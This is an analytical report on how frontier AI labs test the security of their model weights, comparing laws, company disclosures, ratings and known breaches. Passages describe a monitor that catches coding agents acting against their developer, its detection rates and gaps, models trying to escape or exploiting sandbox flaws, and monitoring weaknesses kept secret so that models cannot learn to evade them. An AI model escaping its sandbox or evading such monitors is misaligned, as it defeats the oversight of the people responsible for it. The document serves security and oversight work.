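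The chapter's protections against insiders also go further than those in Anthropic's 2025 standard. Companies should run background checks on employees and contractors who have access to unreleased weights or might reasonably obtain it, including those Anthropic calls sophisticated insiders. They should also train staff to recognise and report insider threats, keep models in isolated environments so that they cannot easily copy themselves out, and check training data for tampering. A red team could test the isolation with the kind of escape program that RAND describes for SL4. It could test the data checks by slipping harmless altered data into a training set to see whether anyone notices.

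Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The signatories have therefore promised to red-team their networks and premises, whatever their own frameworks contain, which barely qualifies them for the third grade. The Code sets no interval for these exercises, so it is unclear exactly when a company would break the promise, but a signatory that had run none after two years would clearly have broken it.

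A company that does not sign still has to meet Article 55 and must show by other means that its protection is adequate. It could do so with a red-team exercise, or it could try to rely on certificates and a description of its controls. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from both signatories and non-signatories, and to fine them. It could ask when a company last attacked its own network, who the testers were and how far they got.

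The Commission's AI Office will learn more than the public. According to the law firm BCLP, signatories must send the office a report on a model's risks and the measures against them before putting the model on the market. They must also report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. That deadline only helps if the company notices the breach, which is far from certain given CISA's experience at the federal agency. Frequent unannounced exercises would show whether a lab could meet its reporting duty.

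CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regards this chapter of the Code as a minimum standard of practice that could influence what people expect of frontier developers worldwide.

### American laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, the cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased model weights from theft and tampering. A developer that never attacks its own systems can comply by describing its other protections. Developers may remove details from the published version for security reasons.

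The law makes promises more binding. If a developer writes in its framework that an outside team will attack its network every year, and then skips a year, California can fine it. A vague framework carries less of this risk, so the law also gives companies a reason to promise less. Zvi wonders whether this is why Anthropic now calls so many of its plans goals instead of commitments, though Anthropic attributes the change to its competitors' behaviour. Anthropic says in its 2026 policy that it addresses the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate documents, so the policy alone may not show everything it has legally bound itself to do.

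New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports. Like California, New York will learn how a developer says it protects its models, and may hear about break-ins the developer notices.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. An audit need not include an attack, so the law still does not require red-team exercises. The White House accord of September 2026 also covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court.

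How much such audits reveal about security testing will depend on what developers have written in their frameworks. If a developer has promised a yearly exercise by an outside team, the auditor can ask for the date, the scope and the testers' report. A developer that has promised only noteworthy security controls can pass the audit without ever having run an exercise.

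## What developers say they have done

An auditor may see a red team's report, but the public has to rely on what developers choose to publish. A useful account includes when the exercise took place, who attacked, which systems they could attack, what access they started with, what they found and what the company fixed. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they have red-teamed their defences, but none of the accounts below includes all six details.

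### OpenAI and SpecterOps

In 2025 OpenAI announced a partnership with SpecterOps, the security firm that later helped AISI build the Zero Energy network, to test OpenAI's defences. The following April, SpecterOps (2026) said it had years of experience with red teams and defenders at large companies and government agencies, "including OpenAI itself".

OpenAI has named SpecterOps as an outside tester, and SpecterOps has acknowledged the work, so OpenAI reaches the fifth of the six grades of evidence, though only just. SpecterOps's wording could mean that it attacked OpenAI's network, worked alongside OpenAI's own red team, or trained the defenders. SpecterOps gives no dates, scope, starting access, findings or repairs, and it doesn't mention model weights.

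SpecterOps describes the kind of attack path it usually looks for. A developer's account may have permissions on GitHub, a service for storing code, that expose the secret keys of an automated build system. A help-desk role may allow its holder to issue login tokens. The software that manages company laptops can run commands on the machines of people with far-reaching access. According to SpecterOps, each permission may look reasonable on its own, and the danger comes from combining them. These are general examples, and SpecterOps does not say it found any of them at OpenAI.

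The two companies also have other business together. SpecterOps made its statement while announcing that OpenAI had admitted it to Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives vetted defenders access to models with stronger hacking abilities. In August 2026, staff from both companies appeared at a session SpecterOps hosted at the Black Hat security conference. A firm that gets tools and publicity from its client has more to lose by contradicting it, though none of this shows that the tests were too gentle.

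One speaker at that session said that a company nobody has hacked may be good at security or merely lucky, and that it needs regular tests to find out which (CyberWire, *Frontier models and the future of cyber defense*, 2026).

### OpenAI's Defense Factory

OpenAI has published far more about a different kind of work. In 2026 it declared an internal emergency and moved more than 250 people from its security, product and research departments into a search for flaws in over 100 service areas. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes how this sprint became a permanent operation called the Defense Factory, in which AI agents do most of the routine work:

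1. Agents list OpenAI's systems and match them to the teams that own them.
2. They scan the code, look for attack paths and collect earlier reports of flaws.
3. They try to reproduce each suspected flaw on running software in an isolated environment.
4. They assign the confirmed flaws to the right teams.
5. They write and test a repair, and people review the important changes.

The company gives several results, though no total number of findings and no dates for the sprint.

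| Figure | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 53 | Urgent or high-priority issues closed on the first day | How many others remained |
| 37% | Findings that duplicated another finding | How many different flaws there were |
| 19.5% | Findings that agents reproduced on running software | How many of the rest were real |
| 0.81% | False alarms after the check on running software | How many real flaws the check missed |
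| 0.53% | Repairs that OpenAI later withdrew | How many repairs stayed in place without closing the flaw |

Suppose Tarnfield, the imaginary lab, runs a similar search that produces 1,000 findings, with the same rates as OpenAI's. Removing duplicates leaves 630. The agents reproduce 19.5% of these, which gives Tarnfield about 123 confirmed flaws and 507 unconfirmed findings. If only one in twenty of the unconfirmed findings is real, Tarnfield still has about 25 flaws that its low false-alarm rate does not reflect. OpenAI had a version of this problem, and had to learn to distinguish a flaw that didn't reproduce from a test that couldn't run because some software or setting was missing.

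To its credit, OpenAI also looked at what happened after repairs, and found that some patches its engineers had approved had not yet reached every machine. It then began to check deployed repairs, first in a small trial and later more widely. It is unclear how far this has gone, because OpenAI says in one place that the Defense Factory independently retests deployed fixes, but in a more detailed description calls the software for doing this "proposed". Even partial retesting goes beyond the EU rules for banks.

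### Finding flaws and reaching a target

The Defense Factory is not a security red-team exercise in the narrow sense, because its agents look for as many flaws as possible instead of pursuing one chosen asset. More than 250 employees knew about the sprint, so it could not test whether OpenAI's defenders would notice an intruder. OpenAI's account does not mention any attempt to deceive the help desk by phone or enter an office. The agents test suspected flaws in fresh copies of OpenAI's systems, and each copy is discarded after the run. This makes the results easy to repeat but leaves out the clutter of the live network.

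The second step is the closest to red-teaming, because agents that look for attack paths can combine several flaws. However, OpenAI does not say whether it gave the agents the goal of reaching model weights, or whether any path led to the weights.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says in *The Defender's Window* that he asked one of the company's publicly available models to check the security of his personal website. In about 15 minutes it found 13 issues, including an outdated piece of software and a missing setting that would have stopped strangers from forging emails in his name. The model then fixed the issues in about an hour. Brockman thinks many of them were probably harmless on their own but that an attacker could have combined them with other weaknesses. The model did not try to take over the site, so he still doesn't know whether anyone could have.

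He describes OpenAI's own defence as having four parts:

- Models check new code for flaws before engineers deploy it.
- Models also examine almost all security alerts before a person sees them.
- AI continuously looks for attack paths, and tests whether the security properties that OpenAI believes in actually hold.
- The company is investing in basic protections, so that several independent controls would have to fail at once before a disaster.

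The third part could include real red-teaming. At Tarnfield, one such property might be that no customer-facing server can read the weights of an unreleased model. An agent that starts on one of those servers and tries every day to read the weights would be running a narrow, automated red-team exercise. Brockman gives no examples of the properties, reports no results and mentions no outside tester, so his account adds little to OpenAI's grade.

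The other parts create new work for human testers. If a model reviews almost every alert first, it may dismiss an alert about a real intruder as harmless. An unannounced exercise could measure how often that happens. Testers could also check Brockman's independent controls one at a time, as RAND recommends for security layers.

### Anthropic's exercises and audits

In its May 2025 report on ASL-3, Anthropic states that it used red-team exercises to simulate attacks and find gaps in its controls. This is a claim about the past, so it earns the fourth grade. The statement comes at the end of a list of six kinds of attack that Anthropic had considered:

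- taking over employees' devices
- attacking through suppliers
- breaking into offices or coercing staff
- attacking cloud services
- turning limited access into wider access
- moving the stolen data out

Anthropic does not say which of these the exercises covered, when they took place, who the testers were, what access they started with or what they found.

In the same report, Anthropic says that outside auditors reviewed an early design of its ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. A design review can identify missing controls but can't show whether existing ones work. To test that, Anthropic relies on penetration testers and red-teamers, who probe its infrastructure and products for weaknesses that could endanger the weights. Anthropic has a fixed process for repairing what auditors find but does not publish a repair rate.

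Anthropic also planned to reduce the number of "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. These would be a natural place for testers to start, because a rule that two people must approve any access to the weights does little good if one old program is exempt. The number of exceptions, and how many of them testers managed to use, would be a better measure of Anthropic's progress than the number of new controls, which it puts at over 100.

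Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in February 2026, has an appendix on protecting model weights that lists ten controls and explains the purpose of each. For instance, people with powerful cloud accounts must log in again every hour, which limits how long a thief can use a stolen session. Anthropic also rejects sensitive operations that come from outside approved network locations, even if the credentials are valid. But the appendix mentions no exercise, tester or test result, so it gives no evidence that anyone has tried to get past the controls.

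Anthropic did publish test results for another of its defences, a model that supervises its coding agents and raises an alarm if one seems to be acting against the company's interests. In an early trial, the supervisor caught 91% of 187 artificial subtle attacks, all of 37 simpler cases from AISI, and 98% of 46 cases from another group of researchers. It also caught all five real work sessions that Anthropic had altered to include an attack.

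These figures cover only the first stage of detection. The supervisor raises about 10,000 alarms a week, and a second model removes common kinds of false alarm. A researcher then reviews summaries of the rest and about 20 full transcripts. Anthropic did not test the second model. If it wrongly dismissed one real attack in five, the 91% would fall to 73%. Nobody had adjusted the attacks in the five altered sessions to get past the supervisor, which a determined attacker would do. Still, Anthropic published the number of cases, the success rates and the main limits of the test without giving attackers instructions. It could describe its exercises against human intruders in the same way.

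### The August 2026 reports

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published in August 2026, contains another appendix on weight security. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the document on the security blog ai.rud.is, lists the same ten controls and says Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six. In February, Anthropic marked a redaction on only one control. The increase could mean that Anthropic found more weaknesses, or only that it became more open about their existence.

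Anthropic says that no frontier developer can currently stop the states and sophisticated insiders that ASL-3 leaves out. It also expects the task to become harder, partly because stealing the weights becomes more attractive as Anthropic closes other routes, for example by making customers prove who they are and making it harder to train a copy on its models' answers. A test result from last year may therefore be out of date even if the defences haven't changed.

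According to ai.rud.is, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems in early 2026 and reported vulnerabilities. Because METR is a named outside tester, Anthropic also reaches the fifth grade, but only for the part METR tested.

Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praises Anthropic for revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose. His favourable view depends on Anthropic not silently leaving out the worst. He notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with some power over the company, could have requested an outside review of the report but had not. Anthropic's report covers events up to 15 July, a month before publication, which Zvi considers a long gap at the current speed of development.

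Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a company-wide project similar to OpenAI's sprint. In early April, Anthropic put better defences ahead of other work, including research where necessary. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features. Among other changes, it reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to systems that contain weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic unless someone has allowed it.

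Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its normal work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic does not publish the criteria. Meeting them would be strong evidence of better security if testers had to try and fail to repeat an earlier break-in, but much weaker evidence if the team only had to complete a list of repairs.

Anthropic reports that since it developed Claude Mythos Preview, it has used its models to look for weaknesses in its own sandboxes, the isolated environments in which it trains and tests models. It now asks outside evaluators to do something similar before they test an unreleased model with reduced safeguards against hacking. The model first examines the sandbox's configuration for flaws and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. A person supervises closely, the sandbox has no internet access, and ideally the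 test takes place inside a second sandbox.

This resembles the escape test that RAND recommends at SL4, but the attacker is far more inventive than a simple program. Anthropic does not publish the results of its own escape attempts. It separately reviewed records of recent internal evaluations, in which the models had been given other tasks. In the evaluations that used its sandbox tools, it found no model that had broken out to reach forbidden outside systems, although models had exploited various configuration mistakes. The escape attempts and the review both concern models trying to get out, so they don't show whether a thief could get in.

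### Missing details

| Account | Date of the work | Tester | Scope | Starting access | Findings | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecterOps on OpenAI, April 2026 | "Years" of work with many clients | SpecterOps | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| OpenAI on the Defense Factory | Missing | Own staff and models | Over 100 service areas | Source code and system records | Rates without totals | 53 issues closed on day one; some retesting |
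| Brockman on OpenAI | Continuous | Models | Products, infrastructure and systems | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Before May 2025 | Missing | Infrastructure and products | Missing | Missing | A process, but no rate |
| Anthropic on its sandboxes, August 2026 | Since the development of Mythos Preview | Own models | Training and testing sandboxes | Inside the sandbox | Missing for the escape attempts | Repairs under way, no rate |

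None of the accounts of human testers includes their starting access, the detail outsiders would most need to interpret a result. The table covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, but Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek may also run exercises and may have published information about them.

### Red teams in very large companies

AI is only part of what Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon do. If one of them says that its red team attacks its systems all year round, the team may have spent that time on email, online shopping or advertising rather than AI.

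If a company has 50 divisions and its red team attacks ten of them at random each year, the AI division has a 20% chance of being attacked in any one year and a 51% chance of not being attacked in three years. A real company would probably give its AI division priority, but outsiders can't assume this unless the company says so.

Some tests elsewhere in the company help the AI division. If all employees use one login system, an attack on that system also tests the first part of a path to the weights, but not the storage servers, the scheduler for training runs or the weight interface. A statement about the corporate red team should therefore count towards the AI developer's grade only if it mentions training systems, weights or the researchers' accounts.

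The same companies also run other developers' models. Anthropic offers its main commercial models through its own service and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. A red team at one of these cloud companies may therefore also be testing how well Anthropic's weights are protected. To describe such an exercise precisely, the company would need to say whether it included other developers' models and whether those developers were given the findings.

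A developer that releases its weights openly, as DeepSeek often does, no longer has to worry about theft of the released models. It still has to protect unreleased models, customer data and training code. An intruder who tampers with a model during training could harm everyone who later downloads it, so the developer's red team should concentrate on sabotage rather than test only how finished weights are stored.

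### Bounties, certificates and job advertisements

A company with a bug bounty can publish how many reports it received and how quickly it fixed the flaws, which is more than most red-team statements include. What a bounty tests depends on its rules. In the same 2025 report, Anthropic describes one bounty for jailbreaks of its models and mentions bounty work on its infrastructure and products. Only the infrastructure and product work is relevant to theft. But bounty hunters typically have to stop once they have demonstrated a flaw, so the company doesn't learn how much further an intruder could have gone. The rules also usually forbid deceiving its staff.

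A tip from outside can also reveal something that no exercise found. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, such a tip alerted Anthropic to an access flaw at its suppliers in April 2026. A channel for tips is therefore useful even if a company has a good red team.

Certificates come from audits. Anthropic listed four in 2025:

- SOC 2 Type 2, for which an auditor checks whether the company's controls worked over a period of time
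- ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security
- ISO 42001, a similar standard for managing AI
- CSA STAR Level 2, an outside assessment of cloud security

The four certificates do not raise a company's grade. An auditor might ask for penetration test results, but a company can hold all four without anyone having tried to steal its weights.

Job advertisements are weaker evidence still, although they can be specific. Suppose Tarnfield advertises for someone to "plan and carry out covert attacks on our training clusters". This shows that Tarnfield wants such attacks and considers the training clusters a target, which its official statements may not mention, but not whether it hired anyone or whether the new employee ever received permission to attack. If the same advertisement appears for a year, it may mean that the team is growing or that the post is still empty. Staff numbers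 have similar limits. Anthropic said in May 2025 that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles, which shows that it had people who could run or respond to an exercise but not how they spent their time.

A job advertisement is most useful as a reason to ask the company a question. If Tarnfield replies that the new team carried out two covert exercises last year, that answer receives the fourth grade.

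### How much secrecy is necessary

Developers have good reasons to keep a red team's full report private, since it describes routes to the model weights that may still be open when the testers finish. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) gives two grounds for removing text from the public version: the information would increase the risk of misuse, or it is commercially sensitive and the public would gain too little from it. The company's August 2026 report adds another reason. As ai.rud.is explains, Anthropic withheld specific weaknesses in its monitoring to keep them out of search engines and training data, because a future model might otherwise learn how to avoid the monitoring.

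These reasons apply to the details of an attack much more than to its outline. Tarnfield could publish the following without describing a single flaw:

"Between March and May, an outside firm spent twelve weeks trying to reach our unreleased weights. Our security staff did not know about the test. The testers imitated a criminal group and started with an ordinary employee's account. They found eleven serious weaknesses. We have repaired nine, and the testers confirmed eight of those repairs by attacking again."

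An attacker learns from this that two serious flaws remain open and a third may be, but not where they are. A sensible attacker would already assume that a large company has some open flaws. The public learns whether the test was realistic and whether the company repaired what it found. OpenAI has shown with the Defense Factory that a lab can publish rates of duplicates, false alarms and withdrawn repairs while keeping the flaws secret.

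In its statement, Tarnfield doesn't say whether the testers reached the weights. The answer would interest the public most, but it is also the most dangerous fact to publish early, because attackers could learn that a usable path exists. Tarnfield could wait until the testers have confirmed that the path is closed, and set a publication deadline so that the delay can't become permanent.

Naming the firm also creates a risk that thieves might attack it instead of the lab, because its files may describe the whole attack route. A lab could ask the testers to delete or return the sensitive files before naming the firm. SpecterOps already advertises OpenAI as a client, so keeping the firm's name secret would not protect OpenAI.

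A more serious objection is that publishing figures changes how labs behave. If the public judges labs by the share of flaws they repair, a lab can raise its rate by having testers collect a hundred trivial flaws and repairing ninety-five of them, even if the remaining five would let an attacker reach the model weights. A lab might also choose a scope so narrow that the testers find nothing. Reporting findings by severity, along with the scope, the class of attacker and the starting access, would make both tactics easier to notice. It would also help if all labs used the same form, because a lab that is alone in publishing bad results looks worse than a rival that publishes nothing.

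Some details have to stay secret, but an outsider can check whether a company has withheld too much. For its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic gave METR and an internal review team the full text and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. The same arrangement could work for red-team reports. The reviewer, who would need experience attacking networks, would compare the full report with the public summary and state whether the summary is accurate.

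## What surveys, ratings and expert estimates say

Because AI developers publish so little about their own security red-teaming, outsiders have looked for other ways to compare them. Several groups rate AI companies on safety, relying mostly on what the companies publish. A few experts have also estimated how secure the labs are, mostly from private knowledge that nobody else can check.

### A safety index that leaves out theft

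The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected public documents, press reports and companies' answers to a questionnaire until 3 June. Seven outside experts graded the companies, each choosing how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. Out of a maximum of 4.3, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. No other company scored above 1.32.

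None of the indicators behind these scores covers how often the companies attack their own networks. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot assess what companies spend on protecting model weights because they rarely disclose it. It looks instead at how they assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. This mainly shows whether a company has checked if its model could help a hacker, rather than how hard the model is to steal.

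Two indicators are less relevant than they sound. One, on identifying risks, mentions red-teaming only as a way to find out what an AI system might do. The other, on bug bounties, focuses on model behaviour, such as jailbreaks, rather than ordinary security flaws. xAI's bounty doesn't fit this indicator because it excludes model behaviour. It covers flaws in logins, permissions and infrastructure, and pays up to $20,000 for the most serious. Bounties of this kind are more useful against theft than bounties for model behaviour.

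The index does consider security when it assesses companies' safety frameworks, where one indicator is partly about how a company controls access to its models. Reviewers praised Google DeepMind for linking its models' capabilities to RAND's security levels. But its framework adopts only the goals and principles behind those levels, not RAND's concrete measures, so the company could aim for SL3 without hiring the elite outside team that RAND requires at that level.

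### Comparing the frameworks

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve developers without grading them. METR introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and by December 2025 twenty companies had promised to publish one. The security of model weights is one of the nine elements the comparison tracks and appears in every framework except that of Naver, a South Korean company, but testing that security is not a separate element.

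The passages that METR quotes on weight security differ widely:

- Anthropic expected periodic, independent testing by expert red-teamers.
- Microsoft lists "advanced security red teaming" that imitates attackers trying to steal the weights, with outside testers "where appropriate".
- Cohere, a Canadian developer, lists penetration testing and bug bounties among its existing controls.
- The passages from the other eight don't mention attacking their own systems.

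METR quotes excerpts and shortens some of them, so the eight frameworks may mention testing in passages it left out. For example, it reproduces the heading "Auditing and Transparency" from OpenAI's framework without the text below it.

Microsoft's wording clearly describes security red-teaming because it includes both the goal and the kind of attacker. It therefore counts as a specific promise, the third of the six grades of evidence. But the measure applies only to models that Microsoft rates as high-risk, so outsiders can't tell whether an exercise is due without knowing whether any model has received that rating. The phrase "where appropriate" also allows Microsoft to use only its own staff. The promise doesn't affect the grades in the Future of Life Institute's index, which doesn't cover Microsoft.

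Anthropic dropped its clause in February 2026, so on this point the comparison was out of date within three months.

The Future of Life Institute describes three other ratings. SaferAI, a non-profit, ranks companies by their public safety frameworks and last updated its ranking in July 2026. AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman, evaluates what labs do to prevent catastrophes and was last updated in September 2025. Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, with editions in October 2023 and May 2024, measures how open developers are about their models. SaferAI's ranking can show that a company made a promise and Stanford's index that it disclosed something, but neither can show that a red-teaming exercise took place if the company never mentioned it.

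Some of these ratings also share material. The Future of Life Institute grades safety frameworks using SaferAI's indicators and evidence, although its own panel does the scoring. It also takes part of its list of safety research from AI Lab Watch. If the institute and SaferAI both rank a company's framework highly, they have probably read the same passages with the same questions in mind, so their agreement is only slightly stronger evidence than either rating alone.

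### Why public ratings reward disclosure

Suppose Tarnfield, the imaginary lab, pays an outside firm to attack its weight storage twice a year, fixes what the firm finds and publishes nothing. Its rival Hexley has never run such an exercise, but states in its framework that it "regularly tests its defences against sophisticated threats". A rater who works from public documents has to give Hexley the second grade on the scale used here and Tarnfield the first, which is lower.

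The rater made no mistake in denying Tarnfield credit, because giving it would mean guessing. But the rating misleads readers who treat it as a measure of security. The scoring also lets Tarnfield improve its score by publishing one sentence, without running another test, and gives Hexley little reason to start testing, since its score already includes credit for a test that never happened.

A vague promise is weaker evidence of testing when more labs would make it without testing. Suppose that six of ten labs run exercises, and that four of those six publish a vague promise, as do two of the four that don't test. Four of the six labs with a promise then test (67%), compared with two of the four without one (50%). An outsider who hadn't read the promise would put the chance at 60% for any lab, so reading it raises the estimate by only seven percentage points. A named outside tester would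 raise the estimate to 100% if no lab would falsely name one.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice. Rewarding disclosure is still useful because once Hexley has published its sentence, employees, journalists and regulators can ask for the date of the last test, and a false statement could lead to a fine under California's SB 53. A rating could keep this benefit and reduce the distortion by giving general promises almost no credit. It could also report "not disclosed" separately from "not done", so that readers would not mistake Tarnfield's silence for a failed test.

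### What experts favoured and what they estimated

In 2023 Jonas Schuett and colleagues asked experts from AI labs, universities and civil society which safety practices labs should adopt. Of the 92 people invited, 51 responded, and 98% of those agreed that labs should commission outside red teams before deploying powerful models. The timing suggests that these red teams would test the model. Separate statements covered information security, including protection against espionage. On average, respondents agreed with all 50 statements, so it is hard to tell from the survey which practices they would put first.

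The survey measured which practices experts favoured, so even near-unanimous support for a practice does not show how many labs, if any, follow it. The newer questionnaire for the 2026 safety index covers companies' conduct, but not attacks on their own networks.

RAND's 2024 study of model weights addressed adoption more directly. It listed a few urgent measures, including outside red-teaming that imitates real attackers, and said that frontier companies had not yet widely adopted them. RAND had interviewed staff at these companies, so it probably had good grounds for saying this. But the statement covers the list as a whole and gives no number of labs, so some may already have hired red teams while neglecting other measures.

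A year later, in a May talk titled *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought a few of the most advanced might have begun work on SL4, while some labs were still much lower. She said this was her own estimate and that nobody had stated it publicly. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry that wants US labs to be able to reach SL5 within three years. This work gives her contacts inside the labs, but also a reason to stress how far they have to go.

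If the estimate was right, most labs should have had an outside penetration test by then, because RAND requires one at SL2. RAND requires the elite red team only at SL3, which most labs had not completed. This inference is fairly weak, because a lab can buy better locks and login systems before or after it hires testers, and Thiergart did not say which measures she had counted.

xAI claims in its August 2025 framework, which METR quotes, that its security is sufficient to stop a motivated thief who doesn't work for a state. That is roughly what SL3 should achieve, but the quoted passage doesn't mention a test. Anthropic's August 2026 admission about the most capable states fits Thiergart's view that SL5 was out of reach, but doesn't show how many labs had completed SL3.

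The two estimates can't be combined into a trend because RAND's estimate was about a list of measures in 2024 and Thiergart's was about overall levels of protection in 2025. Red-teaming may well have become more common in between, but neither figure measures it.

### A survey that could settle the question

The Future of Life Institute's questionnaire is a good starting point because it already has detailed questions about outside tests of models, which would need few changes to cover tests of a company's network. Companies have to say who did the testing, whether the testers had financial ties to them, how much access the testers received and for how long, and who controlled publication. OpenAI's answers show that such questions can work. It named six organisations without governance ties to the company but only three without financial ties, so readers know to ask about the other three.

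The format can also let companies avoid answering. Another question lists emergency measures, including a full live drill within the past 12 months, and companies tick the ones they have in place. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, ticked every measure. OpenAI and Anthropic chose "Other". OpenAI described its plans and its ability to withdraw a model but did not mention a drill, and Anthropic referred readers to its policies. A survey on security exercises should therefore offer "yes", "no" and "decline to answer", with any explanation added afterwards.

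It should also begin with the narrow definition of security red-teaming, so that a company can't count tests of its models or a scan of its websites. The survey could then be short:

| Question | Form of answer | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| When did the last exercise end? | Month and year, or "never" | Separates past exercises from plans |
| Who carried out the attack? | Own staff, outside firm or both, with any other business between firm and company | Shows how independent the testers were |
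| Were the weights of an unreleased model a target? | Yes or no | Excludes exercises on unrelated parts of a large company |
| What access did the testers start with, and did the defenders know? | One choice from a short list for each | Shows what a success or failure means |
| How many serious flaws did the testers find, and how many has the company repaired? | Two numbers, plus the repairs confirmed by a second attack | Shows whether the exercise led to improvements |

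There are so few frontier developers that companies not answering could make the result unreliable. Five of the nine companies answered the institute's questionnaire in 2026. Suppose the same five answered this one and four of them reported an exercise in the past year. The share among respondents would be 80%, but the true share could be anywhere from four to eight of the nine companies, or 44% to 89%. The companies that didn't answer would probably differ from those that did. The four that didn't answer in 2026 were Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, and the last three received failing grades overall.

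Anonymity might persuade more companies to take part. A body they trust could collect the answers and publish only totals, such as "six of nine attacked their weight storage in the past year". With so few companies, anonymity would be limited, since a result of none out of nine would expose them all. The totals would show how common the practice is, but customers couldn't use them to choose the more careful developer.

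Somebody would still have to check the labs' answers. The Future of Life Institute says it has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful. For a security survey, outside testers could confirm the date and scope of an exercise without revealing what they found. The survey could also ask security firms how many frontier developers they had attacked in the past year, and whether the model weights were a target. Two firms might count the same client, and exercises by a lab's own staff would be missing, but the firms' totals would provide a rough check on what the labs report.

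## What known breaches show about the tests

Ratings and surveys depend on what companies say about themselves. A break-in can reveal a weakness the company would have preferred to keep quiet, although the company usually decides how much detail to release.

Comparing the incidents below with an exercise of ordinary scope helps show what they mean for testing. In such an exercise, an outside firm spends twelve weeks trying to reach the weights of an unreleased model without the defenders' knowledge. The testers attack the developer's network and staff, starting from the internet or an ordinary employee's account. They don't attack its suppliers or the environments in which it tests its models. None of the incidents is known to have involved the theft of model weights, so a test that looked only for a path to the weights could have missed what mattered in each.

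### Research secrets on a forum

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times article, relies on two unnamed people who knew about the incident. They said the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The article does not explain how the hacker got in, how OpenAI noticed or what it fixed.

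OpenAI told its staff about the hack of its internal forum at a meeting in April 2023 and also informed its board, but it did not tell the public or the police, according to *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024). The hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and executives believed he was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. The public found out 15 months after the staff meeting, only because somebody talked to a newspaper.

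Testers in an ordinary exercise might have searched the same forum for passwords, since people paste them into messages. But if the weights were their only target, they would have had no reason to report the research discussions as a loss. The hacker's breach would also have counted as a failure, because the hacker did not get the weights. To cover this case, a lab has to name its research discussions as a second target.

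If the executives were right about the hacker, someone without a state's resources obtained research secrets, so even a test that imitated a lone hacker would have been worth running. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI at the time, concluded from the break-in that the company was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets, and he wrote to the board to say so. OpenAI later said it disagreed with many of his claims about its work. The break-in supports his view that the defences were weak, but it isn't evidence that any foreign intelligence service had stolen secrets.

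### An engineer who copied files for a year

An employee carried out the best-documented theft from an AI developer. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the software platform for its supercomputing data centres. The US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), the original indictment, alleges that he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. He copied their contents into a notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together.

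Google had many of the usual protections. It limited file access to people who needed it, monitored certain data transfers, logged employees' uploads and compared login locations with badge scans. Ding spent five months in China while the uploads were going on. Prosecutors said that on a later trip, while promoting his own start-up there, he had an intern scan his badge several times to make it look as if he were at his US office, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

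The indictment gives these dates for the discovery:

- On 2 December 2023, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account, and Google detected it.
- On 8 December, he told a Google investigator that he had wanted evidence of his own work. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything.
- On 26 December, he resigned.
- On about 29 December, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. It locked his laptop, searched its records and found the earlier uploads.

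The Wire China reports that a tip prompted the last step. By then, more than 19 months had passed since the first upload, and the evidence had been in Google's own records. The delay after the interview also did harm. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer after he had signed the statement, less than two weeks before he resigned.

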